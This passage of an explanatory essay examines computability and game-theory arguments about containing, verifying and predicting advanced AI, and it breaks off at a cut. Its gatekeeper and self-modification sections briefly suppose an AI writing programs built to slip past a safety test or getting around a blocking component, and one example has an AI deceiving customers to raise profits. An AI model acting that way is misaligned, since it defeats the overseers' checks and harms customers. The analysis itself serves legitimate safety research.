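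Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. For example, suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program ever prints "yes". To find out whether a program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when P stops, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem. For other properties, instead of printing "yes", the new program imitates a program that differs in that property from one that does nothing.

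The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. Anyone can check whether a program is under a thousand lines long.

### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to the question of whether a program will harm people. It describes a program that runs another program in isolation from the world and then carries out a harmful procedure, so it harms people exactly when the isolated program stops. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program would cause harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

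"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" calls a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when it would harm people and allows it to act otherwise. The paper assumes that a superintelligent machine could simulate any computation, would take in data as complex as the state of the world, and would have at least one harmful action available. It concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

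Their definition of containment is so demanding that it excludes a guard that never lets the machine act and one that allows only a few actions already known to be harmless. Both guards prevent all harm, but they also block other harmless actions. The paper's title is misleading because the theorem rules out only a perfect sorting of programs into harmful and harmless.

The ability to simulate any computation isn't enough to make a machine's harmfulness undecidable, either. The proof relies on the fact that running a program in isolation hurts nobody. The undecidability arises because the constructed program harms people after the isolated one stops. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws a similar unsupported conclusion from Gödel's and Turing's theorems, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. People write predictable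 payroll software in ordinary programming languages, which are expressive enough to write any program.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can live without a guarantee of safety. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, but people open apps every day. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and expect some small chance of error to remain even in the best case.

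### Particular programs and restricted designs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge soon published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers need to understand particular programs, not every possible one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Developers could also build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and write its code in a form that is easier to check.

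It can still be hard to tell whether a particular program is safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a forbidden safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have verified the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸ but haven't proved it. A proof would show that the program is safe, so undecidability isn't the obstacle here. A developer who only needs a safe program can avoid the question by deleting the line that opens the safe.

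*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends building AI systems from parts already proved safe and ensuring that the whole system always stops. A standard neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each answer, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, developers could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. But even 100 bits allow about 10³⁰ inputs, far too many to check one by one.

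An easier method is to add a filter that replaces any answer it rejects with a harmless default. The system then can't give an answer that the filter rejects, whatever the network does. But somebody still has to write a filter that recognises harm, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge is the main difficulty in practice.

Loops can also remove the guarantee. A chatbot produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, and an AI agent may call the chatbot repeatedly until the task is finished. Neither process has to end by itself, so developers need to limit the number of steps. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system an objective that penalizes it more and more as it keeps running. That seems less secure than a fixed limit, because it works only if the system acts to avoid the penalty.

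### What a gatekeeper can guarantee

Suppose an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides which ones may run. Pérez-Acle found that running a program that breaks a rule such as "never open the safe" will eventually reveal the violation, but that no set of rules for issuing checkable certificates of safety can cover every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one.

To prove this, take any set of rules that never certifies an unsafe program. Someone can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. The rules can't certify this program, because it would then open the safe and so be unsafe. It therefore searches forever and never opens the safe, which makes it a safe program that the rules can't certify. The program is only a roughly constant amount longer than the code that checks the certificates.

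Other rules are even harder to check. If the rule is to answer every customer eventually, no general method can confirm every case of compliance, and none can confirm every violation. A customer who has waited a year might still get an answer tomorrow, and a program that has answered a million customers might ignore the next one.

A time limit makes all these questions decidable. If programs may run for only an hour, the gatekeeper can test each one for an hour in a sealed environment. But a checker that is always right can't take much less than an hour in the worst case, because a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

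Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2 percent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. These results are reassuring about accidents, but less so about an AI system trying to get past the gatekeeper, because it would have a reason to write programs that the test misses.

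The gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. It doesn't have to classify every program correctly. For example, the eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to the core of an operating system, admits only those it can prove safe and rejects some harmless ones.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that developers can in principle verify one fixed, finite system. The paper argues that this isn't enough if the system can modify itself, because no algorithm can determine for every such system whether a safe version will produce another safe version.

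Gumbau Mezquita also argues, against Melo and colleagues, that nobody could cover all the finite systems the original might turn into. This relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements in a standard logical language that are true of every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

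This conclusion again assumes that if no method can verify every system, no particular system can be verified. Suppose a system can rewrite everything except one small component, which blocks every attempt to send money. An engineer can prove that the system will never send money, however long it keeps learning, as long as it can't alter or bypass that component. Whether a very capable system could find a way around the component is a serious question, but computability theory doesn't answer it.

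Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* describes a related problem for an AI that designs its own successor and acts only when it can prove that the results will be good. Proving that whatever the successor proves is true would let the AI justify trusting it. But if both reason by the same rules, Löb's theorem implies that an AI able to prove this could prove any statement, including false ones. The AI therefore can't fully justify trusting its successor in this way. Haider recommends putting resources into managing risks instead of seeking perfect containment.

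### Yampolskiy's argument about smarter agents

Another argument for unpredictability depends only on the difference in intelligence. Yampolskiy (2019) claims in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody could precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they knew its final goals. He argues that anyone who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system. This contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter than any person.

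The argument infers that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system, which is doubtful. Someone with a copy of a chess engine can predict all its moves by running the copy, even if they barely know the rules. They could use those predictions to play as well as the engine, but few people would call them a brilliant player. One could reply that the person and the copy together are as smart as the engine, but then the argument doesn't apply to people who have a copy of the system, as its developers normally do.

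The step is valid under stricter conditions. Suppose "smarter" means that the system gets better results than any unaided person in the same situations, with the same information and time. An unaided person who could predict every decision in time to act on it could copy the system's decisions and do equally well, so no such person exists.

This version shows only that people must get some predictions wrong. Someone who correctly predicts 95 percent of an engine's moves in a 40-move game misses two, and those two might be enough to lose the game. For many other purposes, 95 percent accuracy would be very useful.

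Yampolskiy has since acknowledged much of this. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, he and Brcic question what "superhuman" means, write that the proof doesn't rule out imperfect predictions precise enough to be useful, and ask how much predictability would be enough.

### The argument that AI is uncontrollable

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that humanity cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. His argument concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully verify and control a simple tic-tac-toe program.

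The proof uses a paradox, which Haider illustrates with the order "Disobey this order". A machine can obey this order only by disobeying it, so no machine can follow every possible order.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that this proof covers only explicit control, in which a machine takes orders literally. The proof would also show that people can't control each other or themselves. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether people could control a machine that interprets orders with common sense or tries to work out what the speaker intended.

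The paradox seems to have little to do with the danger people worry about. A machine that can't follow a contradictory order might still follow every sensible one, including an order to shut down. The proof doesn't show that a more intelligent machine would be worse at following sensible orders.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Yampolskiy's 2019 paper also discusses a more useful idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had noticed how hard it was to write about beings more intelligent than the author, but Yudkowsky argued that people can still be confident about the results such beings will achieve. For example, a spectator can't predict a strong chess engine's next move but can expect it to win. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know what it would do on each turn, only that it would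 try to win.

To predict a win, the spectator has to know what the engine is trying to do and that its opponent is weaker. The game must also give the stronger player a chance to win, unlike tic-tac-toe, where a careful opponent can always avoid losing.

If a company tells an AI system to raise profits and correctly predicts that it will succeed, it still matters a great deal whether the system improves the products or deceives the customers. A chess spectator, by contrast, may not care how the engine wins. Yampolskiy observes that most ways of reaching a desirable result are undesirable, often because of their side effects.

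People may also be able to predict what a smarter agent won't do. Yampolskiy quotes the writer Michael Nielsen, who rejected Vinge's view that the future after superintelligence is unknowable and suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought economic rationality would make some of competing agents' behaviour predictable.

### Coherence and expected utility

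Some writers have gone further and argued that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it were maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the expected payoff of an action, calculated with the agent's own probabilities. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines this argument. It begins with a theorem that an agent will behave in this way if its preferences among gambles meet four conditions:

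- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, but not if the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

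The next step in the argument is that an agent can be led into a sure loss if it breaks these conditions. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot. It starts with an apple and pays a penny for each swap. After three swaps it has an apple again and is three pennies poorer. The argument's conclusion is that advanced systems will maximise expected utility, because developers and competition will presumably weed out such weaknesses.

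Bales finds a problem at each stage. Nobody has shown that breaking the continuity condition leads to a sure loss. An agent that breaks it might pay a penny to avoid even a tiny chance of disaster, but it gets a lower risk in return.

Bales also doubts that advanced systems would avoid every exploitable pattern. When three company directors vote by majority, the board may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each director's preferences are consistent. Companies still vote this way, presumably because few people can exploit these cycles or because voting has other advantages. Perfect consistency would take a lot of computation, and it wouldn't protect a system from lies, threats or better-informed traders.

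The third problem is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Perhaps the agent with the fruit wanted a banana at first, then a carrot and finally an apple, and thought each change worth a penny. More generally, we can always invent a utility function that gives a positive value to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else. So we can't predict anything from the claim that an agent maximises expected utility until we know something about what it values.

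This objection seems to rule out predicting an agent's behaviour from coherence alone. Bales still thinks that the pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, particularly in situations they often face. But useful predictions would need separate evidence about their goals, which the chess spectator has because everyone knows the engine is trying to win.

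### What past behaviour reveals

An agent's past behaviour can be evidence of how it views the world. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that continue to do well when their environment changes. If observers know what such an agent values, they can work out its causal model of the world, meaning what it expects to cause what. For example, they could make one medical treatment gradually less effective and note when the agent switches to another, which shows how effective the agent expects the other treatment to be.

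Observers often see an AI system in only one setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what the system's behaviour there reveals about its choices in a new setting. They assume that the AI maximises expected utility under its own model of the world, and that this model is correct about the effects of its decisions in the original setting.

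In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, whose results are related to blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree completely about the original patients but not about the new ones:

| Share of patients with a good result | Treatment A | Treatment B |
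|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would give the new patients B, and an AI with the second would give them A. Nobody could tell which model an AI had from its earlier choices and their results.

Only 40 percent of the original patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. With treatment B, all of them did well. The other 60 percent might all do well or all do badly once the drug changes their blood pressure, so B's success rate could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. With treatment A, half of the 40 percent did well, so its success rate could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. These ranges overlap, so observers can't rule out either choice.

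Suppose instead that 90 percent of the original patients already had that blood pressure, and that 90 percent of these did well with B and 50 percent with A. Then B must succeed for at least 81 percent of the new patients and A for at most 55 percent. An AI that meets the assumptions would choose B, whichever model it had. Bellot and colleagues proved that for changes of this kind, observers can rule out a decision if and only if some alternative's worst case is better than that decision's best case.

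Good predictions therefore depend on how closely the new setting resembles the old one. Once observers know the success rates in the old setting, a longer record from it doesn't help. Bellot and colleagues also proved that observers can't infer from behaviour alone whether an AI's world model represents its decisions as fair or harmful. They see this as a reason to design or examine that model directly.

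Test scores have a related weakness. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that if a system fails at any task, an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can overturn a claim that it is generally competent. The proof shifts a small share of the weight to a task the system fails. But shifting 1 percent of the weight can raise the failure rate by at most one percentage point, so a system that passes comfortably should still pass after a small enough change.

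## Proofs about computing cost: equilibria that are hard to reach

A simple algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in any two-player game with a finite table of payoffs, whereas no algorithm can solve the halting problem. The equilibrium algorithm repeatedly guesses which actions each player uses, solves linear equations for probabilities that make those actions equally good, and checks whether either player could gain by switching. If each player has 50 actions, there are about 10³⁰ possible guesses, and a computer testing a billion a second could need 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods are much quicker on most games, but every known method takes exponentially long on some.

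Zero-sum games don't have this problem. When Moriarty chased Holmes, he could find his best probability p of going to Dover by making v as large as possible under two conditions:

- 150p − 50 ≥ v, in case Holmes goes to Dover
- 100 − 100p ≥ v, in case Holmes gets off at Canterbury

The answer is p = 0.6, as before, and v = 40. Holmes's probabilities don't appear, because Moriarty only has to guard against the worst that Holmes could do. Both conditions are linear, and linear programming solves such problems quickly even with thousands of actions. In a general-sum game the opponent isn't trying to hurt you, so you can't predict what they will do by assuming the worst. Each player's best choice depends on probabilities that the other player is still working out.

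### PPAD-completeness

The End of the Line problem can be pictured as a vast number of houses joined by one-way streets, with at most one street into each house and at most one out. A short program gives the next and previous house for any address. The starting house has a street out and none in. Following the streets from there must eventually lead to a dead end, because there are finitely many houses and the path can't return to one it has already passed. The task is to find that dead end or any other house where a path starts or stops. With 100-bit addresses, the path could pass through 10³⁰ houses, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

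In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD as the class of problems that a fast (polynomial-time) method can convert into End of the Line. Finding a Nash equilibrium is in this class because Nash's proof relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which one can prove by following such a path. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every other PPAD problem can be quickly converted into it, so a fast method for one PPAD-complete problem would yield a fast method for every problem in PPAD.

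*A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers proved that equilibria are this hard to compute. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved it for games with four players. Two teams independently extended the proof to three players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two. With three or more players, the exact equilibrium probabilities may be irrational numbers, so the theorems concern only extremely close approximations.

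The proofs build games whose equilibria perform calculations on the players' probabilities. For example, suppose player X shows heads with probability x, and we want player Z to show heads with the same probability. We add a checker, who bets on X or Z and wins if that player shows heads. Z wins by showing heads when the checker bets on X, or tails when the checker bets on Z. If Z showed heads less often than X, the checker would always bet on X, and Z would then do best to always show heads. If Z showed heads more often than X, the checker would always bet on Z, and Z would then do best to always show tails. Both cases are contradictions, so the two probabilities are equal in every equilibrium. Similar devices add, subtract and compare probabilities. A large enough set of these devices can represent the street program, and any equilibrium of the whole game then reveals the end of a path.

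PPAD-completeness differs from the better-known NP-completeness. A typical NP-complete problem is to decide whether a solution exists, whereas Nash proved that an equilibrium always does. That guarantee doesn't extend to equilibria that must meet an extra condition. Li and colleagues note that deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which a particular action has positive probability is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

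Researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems are slow to solve, but nobody has proved it. They believe it because a fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all the others, and nobody has found one.

### Why learning doesn't get round this

A computer can simulate players who adjust to each other over many rounds without calculating an equilibrium. If some easily computed way of adjusting always led them to an equilibrium within a reasonable number of rounds, the simulation would solve a PPAD-complete problem quickly.

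Two further theorems don't depend on unproven assumptions about computing. In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied "uncoupled" dynamics, in which each player sees what everyone is doing but knows only their own payoffs. They proved that if players adjust their mixed strategies smoothly and deterministically, responding only to the current strategies, no uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium.

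A three-player version of matching pennies shows why. The first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

1. Suppose the second player is at exactly one half. The first is then indifferent, so anything the first does is a best response.
2. For any nearby strategies of the first and third players, slightly different payoffs for the second and third would make this combination the only equilibrium. The first player can't see those payoffs, so the rule must keep the first player still, in case this is the equilibrium.
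3. Near the equilibrium, the first player therefore responds only to the second player's distance from one half. By the same reasoning, the second responds only to the third and the third only to the first.
4. So no player corrects their own error. In a system like this, the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink add up to zero, so they can't all shrink. (A technical condition excludes the borderline case where every rate is zero.)

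Players can get round this theorem if they remember past play and sometimes choose at random. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that players who remember two rounds can reach an equilibrium with probability one, in any game that has an equilibrium without randomising. Each player repeats their action if everyone played the same action in both rounds and their own was a best response. Otherwise they choose at random. The search is blind, and 30 players with two actions each have about a billion possible combinations. In 2010 Hart and Yishay Mansour proved that the communication any uncoupled procedure needs can grow exponentially with the number of players.

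In 2023, Jason Milionis, Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and Kelly Spendlove removed the restriction on information. Their players may know every payoff and have unlimited computing power, but they must follow a rule that makes their next mixed strategies a continuous function of their current ones. They proved that in some games no such rule converges to the equilibria, where convergence means that the equilibria are exactly the points to which play can keep returning under arbitrarily small disturbances.

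Milionis and co-authors used a game with three actions for each player, whose equilibria form a closed loop. The set of all strategy pairs has no hole. If play flowed to the loop from every starting point, it would continuously shrink a set without a hole onto a loop that has one, which is impossible. Games like this are exceptional, because a tiny change in the payoffs breaks the loop. But they also proved a version for approximate equilibria that covers a set of games with positive measure, so a randomly chosen game has some chance of being in that set.

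The definition is strict. It would exclude players with unlimited computing power who agreed on one equilibrium and moved straight towards it from anywhere, because they would also leave every other equilibrium, where nobody had a reason to move. The result seems to weaken Nash equilibrium as a forecast of where play ends up more than it limits what a well-coordinated group of machines could do.

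### What learning can reach

Suppose the two drivers in Chicken can see a traffic light that randomly signals one to go straight and the other to swerve. If both obey, they never crash, and each averages 3, compared with 2.5 when both toss their own coins. This is a correlated equilibrium, a random way of choosing instructions for all the players such that no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. A computer can find one by linear programming, because the unknowns are the probabilities of the possible sets of instructions, and the conditions that no player gains by disobeying are linear in those probabilities.

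Players can approach such outcomes by keeping their regret low. A player's regret after T rounds is how much more they would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given what the others did. A method called Hedge lowers an action's probability as its past losses grow. Whatever the opponents do, Hedge's regret grows no faster than √T, so the regret per round goes to zero.

If every player's regret per round shrinks to zero, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, where each player must decide whether to follow the instructions before seeing them. To reach a full correlated equilibrium, players also need low "swap regret", which compares what they earned with what they would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another. In two-person zero-sum games, each player's average strategy also approaches a Nash equilibrium strategy,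 but in other games it may not. For example, two drivers who take turns going straight each do so half the time, but if they made that choice independently at the same rate, they would crash in a quarter of the rounds.

Regret can be much lower when all the players use the same method. Optimistic Hedge counts the latest loss twice, as a forecast that the next round will be similar. This works well in self-play, because players who adjust gradually make each other's losses easy to forecast. Ha (2026), in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, proved that its regret grows no faster than log T. Ha's *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) then removed the growth altogether. The last column here leaves out constants and the effect of the numbers of players and actions:

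| Method | Bound on total regret grows like | Value at a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge, any opponents | √T | 1,000 |
| Optimistic Hedge, 2015 bound | T^(1/4) | 32 |
| Optimistic Hedge, 2020 bound for two players | T^(1/6) | 10 |
| Optimistic Hedge, 2021 bound | (log T)⁴ | 36,000 |
| Optimistic Hedge, first 2026 bound | log T | 14 |
| Optimistic Hedge, second 2026 bound | does not grow | unknown |

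The 2021 bound was an important advance in theory, but on these figures it only becomes smaller than √T after about 200 billion rounds. The newest bound has a similar weakness, because its proof shows that some limit exists for a given number of players and actions but gives no way to calculate it. Two other methods from 2026 have explicit limits that don't grow with T. With ten players, one includes a factor of 1,000 and the other a factor of 10²¹.

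These results also assume that every player uses the same method with the same settings, and learns after each round what every action would have earned on average. A person bargaining with a machine meets neither condition. The √T bound for Hedge still holds against any opponent, but it also requires the player to learn what the unused actions would have earned.

A correlated equilibrium can also be a bad outcome. Suppose the traffic light signals both drivers to go straight a third of the time, and otherwise picks one of them as before. A driver signaled to go straight knows that the other is equally likely to have received either signal. Going straight and swerving then both average 2.5, so the driver has no reason to disobey. The drivers crash in a third of the rounds and average only 2.33 each.

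### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

Players who don't mind missing a gain of up to ε may be satisfied with an ε-Nash equilibrium. Li and colleagues report that, with payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1, finding one is still PPAD-hard if ε must shrink as 1/poly(n), where n is the number of actions.

If ε is a fixed number, a computer can find an approximate equilibrium faster by searching through lists of k actions for each player, with repeats allowed, where each player chooses evenly among the entries on their list. Drawing the entries at random from each player's equilibrium strategy shows that, when k is about 12 log n/ε², some pair of lists is close enough to the equilibrium. The search takes roughly n^(log n) steps, more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. The saving appears only in enormous games. For 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, each list would have about 8,300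 entries, and trying every possible set of actions would be quicker.

Methods that are fast in the usual sense guarantee much less. The best one in Li and colleagues' survey gets ε down to just above 1/3, so a player could still gain about a third of the payoff range by switching strategies. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites a later algorithm that gets ε below 1/3.

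### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some of the evidence that approximate equilibria are hard to compute came from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. ETH stated that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it separately.

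*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a constant times n·log log n/√(log n). This eventually falls below cn for any c, but only just. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that he expects the algorithm will never beat the programs people already use for such problems.

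The practical effect is therefore nil, but theorems that assumed ETH lose their support. Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true. The results about equilibria depend on different assumptions:

| Result | Assumption behind the claim that it is slow | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an almost exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete | PPAD problems have no fast method | None |
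| Deciding whether an equilibrium uses a given action is NP-hard | P and NP are different | None |
| Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes about n^(log n) steps, for some fixed ε | ETH for PPAD | None directly |
| Finding one whose total payoff is also near the best possible takes about n^(log n) steps | ETH | Loses its support |
| Uncoupled players may need exponentially many messages | None | None |

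For the third result, Aviad Rubinstein used "ETH for PPAD", a separate hypothesis about End of the Line. It allows the exponent in the running time to fall short of n by powers of log n. Even if someone used OpenAI's algorithm on End of the Line, the exponent would shrink by less than a factor of √(log n), which would not refute the hypothesis. But people believed it largely because it resembled ETH, so it probably deserves less confidence than before.

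*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which would largely preserve the fourth result. This hypothesis implies that no method solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. OpenAI's algorithm is too slow to contradict this. The proof of the fourth result converts a 3-SAT problem with n variables into a game with roughly 2^√n actions. A fast method for such games would therefore solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^√n steps, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out.

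OpenAI also strengthened the case for hardness. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015) conjectured that circuits like those in the PPAD proofs stay hard to solve even if a solution may violate a small fraction of the gates and satisfy the rest only approximately. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof of this conjecture. Rubinstein's theorem follows more directly from this result, though the derivation still assumes ETH for PPAD. The fraction has to be small, because *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) gives a fast method for any fixed error when more than a fifth of the gates may be violated.

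In *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash*, Kothari and Mehta avoid such hypotheses by proving limits for one broad class of algorithms, which use only a simplified version of the game. A machine could get around those limits by using a different kind of algorithm.

### Hard games and ordinary games

If PPAD problems are hard, no person, machine or market can quickly find an equilibrium in every game. Extra speed helps little in the worst case. If an End of the Line problem can only be solved by following the path, a millionfold speed advantage over a rival lets a machine handle addresses only 20 bits longer in the same time.

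Most games may be far from the worst case. Li and colleagues report that if every payoff in a two-player game is an independent random number, a fast algorithm finds an equilibrium with high probability. Players in large random games hardly need an equilibrium, because if both choose evenly among 1,000 actions, usually neither can gain more than about 0.08 by switching strategy. But real games don't have purely random payoffs, and the hard games aren't isolated exceptions. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved, under a standard assumption, that no fast algorithm finds an equilibrium in every game, even after small random changes to the game's payoffs.

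A player can also do well without finding an equilibrium. A player who knows how likely the opponent is to choose each action only needs to compute a best response. If each player has 1,000 actions, this takes about a million multiplications, which a phone can do in well under a second. So a machine that can predict how people play could exploit them even in a game whose equilibria nobody will ever find. If neither player can find an equilibrium, the one who predicts better or searches further still has the advantage, as in chess.

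The hardness of computing equilibria is a more serious obstacle to forecasting how several advanced systems will interact. A regulator who assumes that they will settle into a Nash equilibrium may be unable to calculate which one, and the systems may be unable to reach it.

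## Experiments on people: cooperation, randomness and predictability

People often don't play equilibrium strategies, even in games small enough to solve by hand. Ismail's theorem doesn't require equilibrium play, but it assumes that the human always plays a best response to the machine's strategy and that the machine can't be sure what the human will do. Experiments with the centipede game are relevant to the first assumption, and those with guessing games such as matching pennies to the second.

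### The centipede game in the laboratory

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) were the first to test the centipede game on people, in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*. Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994) describes the set-up. Two pots of money start at 40 cents and 10 cents. The player whose turn it is can take the larger pot and leave the smaller one to the opponent, or pass, which doubles both pots. The game ends after four passes, with $6.40 for the first player and $1.60 for the second. By backward induction, the first player should take the 40 cents at once.

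The subjects were 138 students from Caltech and Pasadena City College, who played for cash and never met the same opponent twice. Only one took the money at every opportunity. One student left with $75 after less than an hour, whereas a first mover who always took the money immediately would have earned $7, including a $3 fee for showing up.

First movers stopped immediately in 7 percent of the four-move games, 1 percent of the six-move games and 15 percent of the games with higher stakes, according to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*. But people did learn. Ho and Su (2010), in *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games*, compare the first and last of the ten rounds in the four-move version:

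| How the game ended | Both players' money together | First round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at move 1 | $0.50 | 0% | 10% |
| Taken at move 2 | $1.00 | 28% | 48% |
| Taken at move 3 | $2.00 | 38% | 35% |
| Taken at move 4 | $4.00 | 24% | 3% |
| Nobody took | $8.00 | 10% | 3% |

These figures give an average of about $1.40 per player in the first round and 80 cents in the tenth. Two players who followed backward induction would have averaged 25 cents. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* repeated the study in 2015 and found that play moved towards the equilibrium somewhat faster.

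Ismail's definition requires a superhuman machine to be able to earn at least the human average, so the required earnings depend on which people are averaged. Beginners average much more than people who have played ten times, because players stop earlier and earn less as they gain experience.

The data also bear on a gap in Ismail's proof, which is that a machine could stop at once as player 1 and never stop as player 2. That machine averages 4.5 points in Ismail's six-move game. In the first round of McKelvey and Palfrey's six-move version, games ended at about move 4.3 on average. If people played Ismail's game the same way, they would average about 4.8 points and the machine would fail the test. That assumption is very uncertain, because the pots in the experiment doubled, whereas Ismail's payoffs grow by a fixed amount, which gives people less reason to continue.

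### Two experiments with chess players

Chess players are used to thinking several moves ahead, so they might reason backwards better than students. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69 percent of highly ranked chess players stopped at the first move, as did all 26 grandmasters. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, followed the same design as closely as they could, but only 3.9 percent of their first movers stopped at the first move, and none of their 16 grandmasters did.

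Levitt and colleagues recruited 206 players at tournaments near Chicago and in Philadelphia in 2008. Paired players sat in separate rooms and didn't know who their opponent was. The pots started at $4 and $1 and doubled with each pass, up to $256 and $64 after six passes. About 45 percent of the games reached the fifth move.

Passing on the first move can be rational here. A first mover who stops at once gets $4. One who passes gets $2 if the opponent then stops, but can take $16 if the opponent passes too, so passing pays better on average unless more than six in seven opponents would stop at the second move. In the experiment by Levitt and colleagues, only about a tenth of the games ended there, and first movers who passed earned $44.85 on average. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's grandmasters may have been just as rational to stop at once, if each expected the other to stop. The working-paper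 version of that study, *Field Centipedes*, reports that students stopped immediately ten times as often against chess players as against each other, which suggests that people respond to what they think of their opponent.

This could explain how both groups were behaving sensibly, but not why only one group of chess players expected their opponents to stop. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players often cooperate, for example by agreeing to a draw or to split the prize money before a game. But the players in the earlier experiment presumably knew these customs too, so the conflict remains unexplained. This is a good reason not to rely on either figure alone.

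### Can people reason backwards when it pays?

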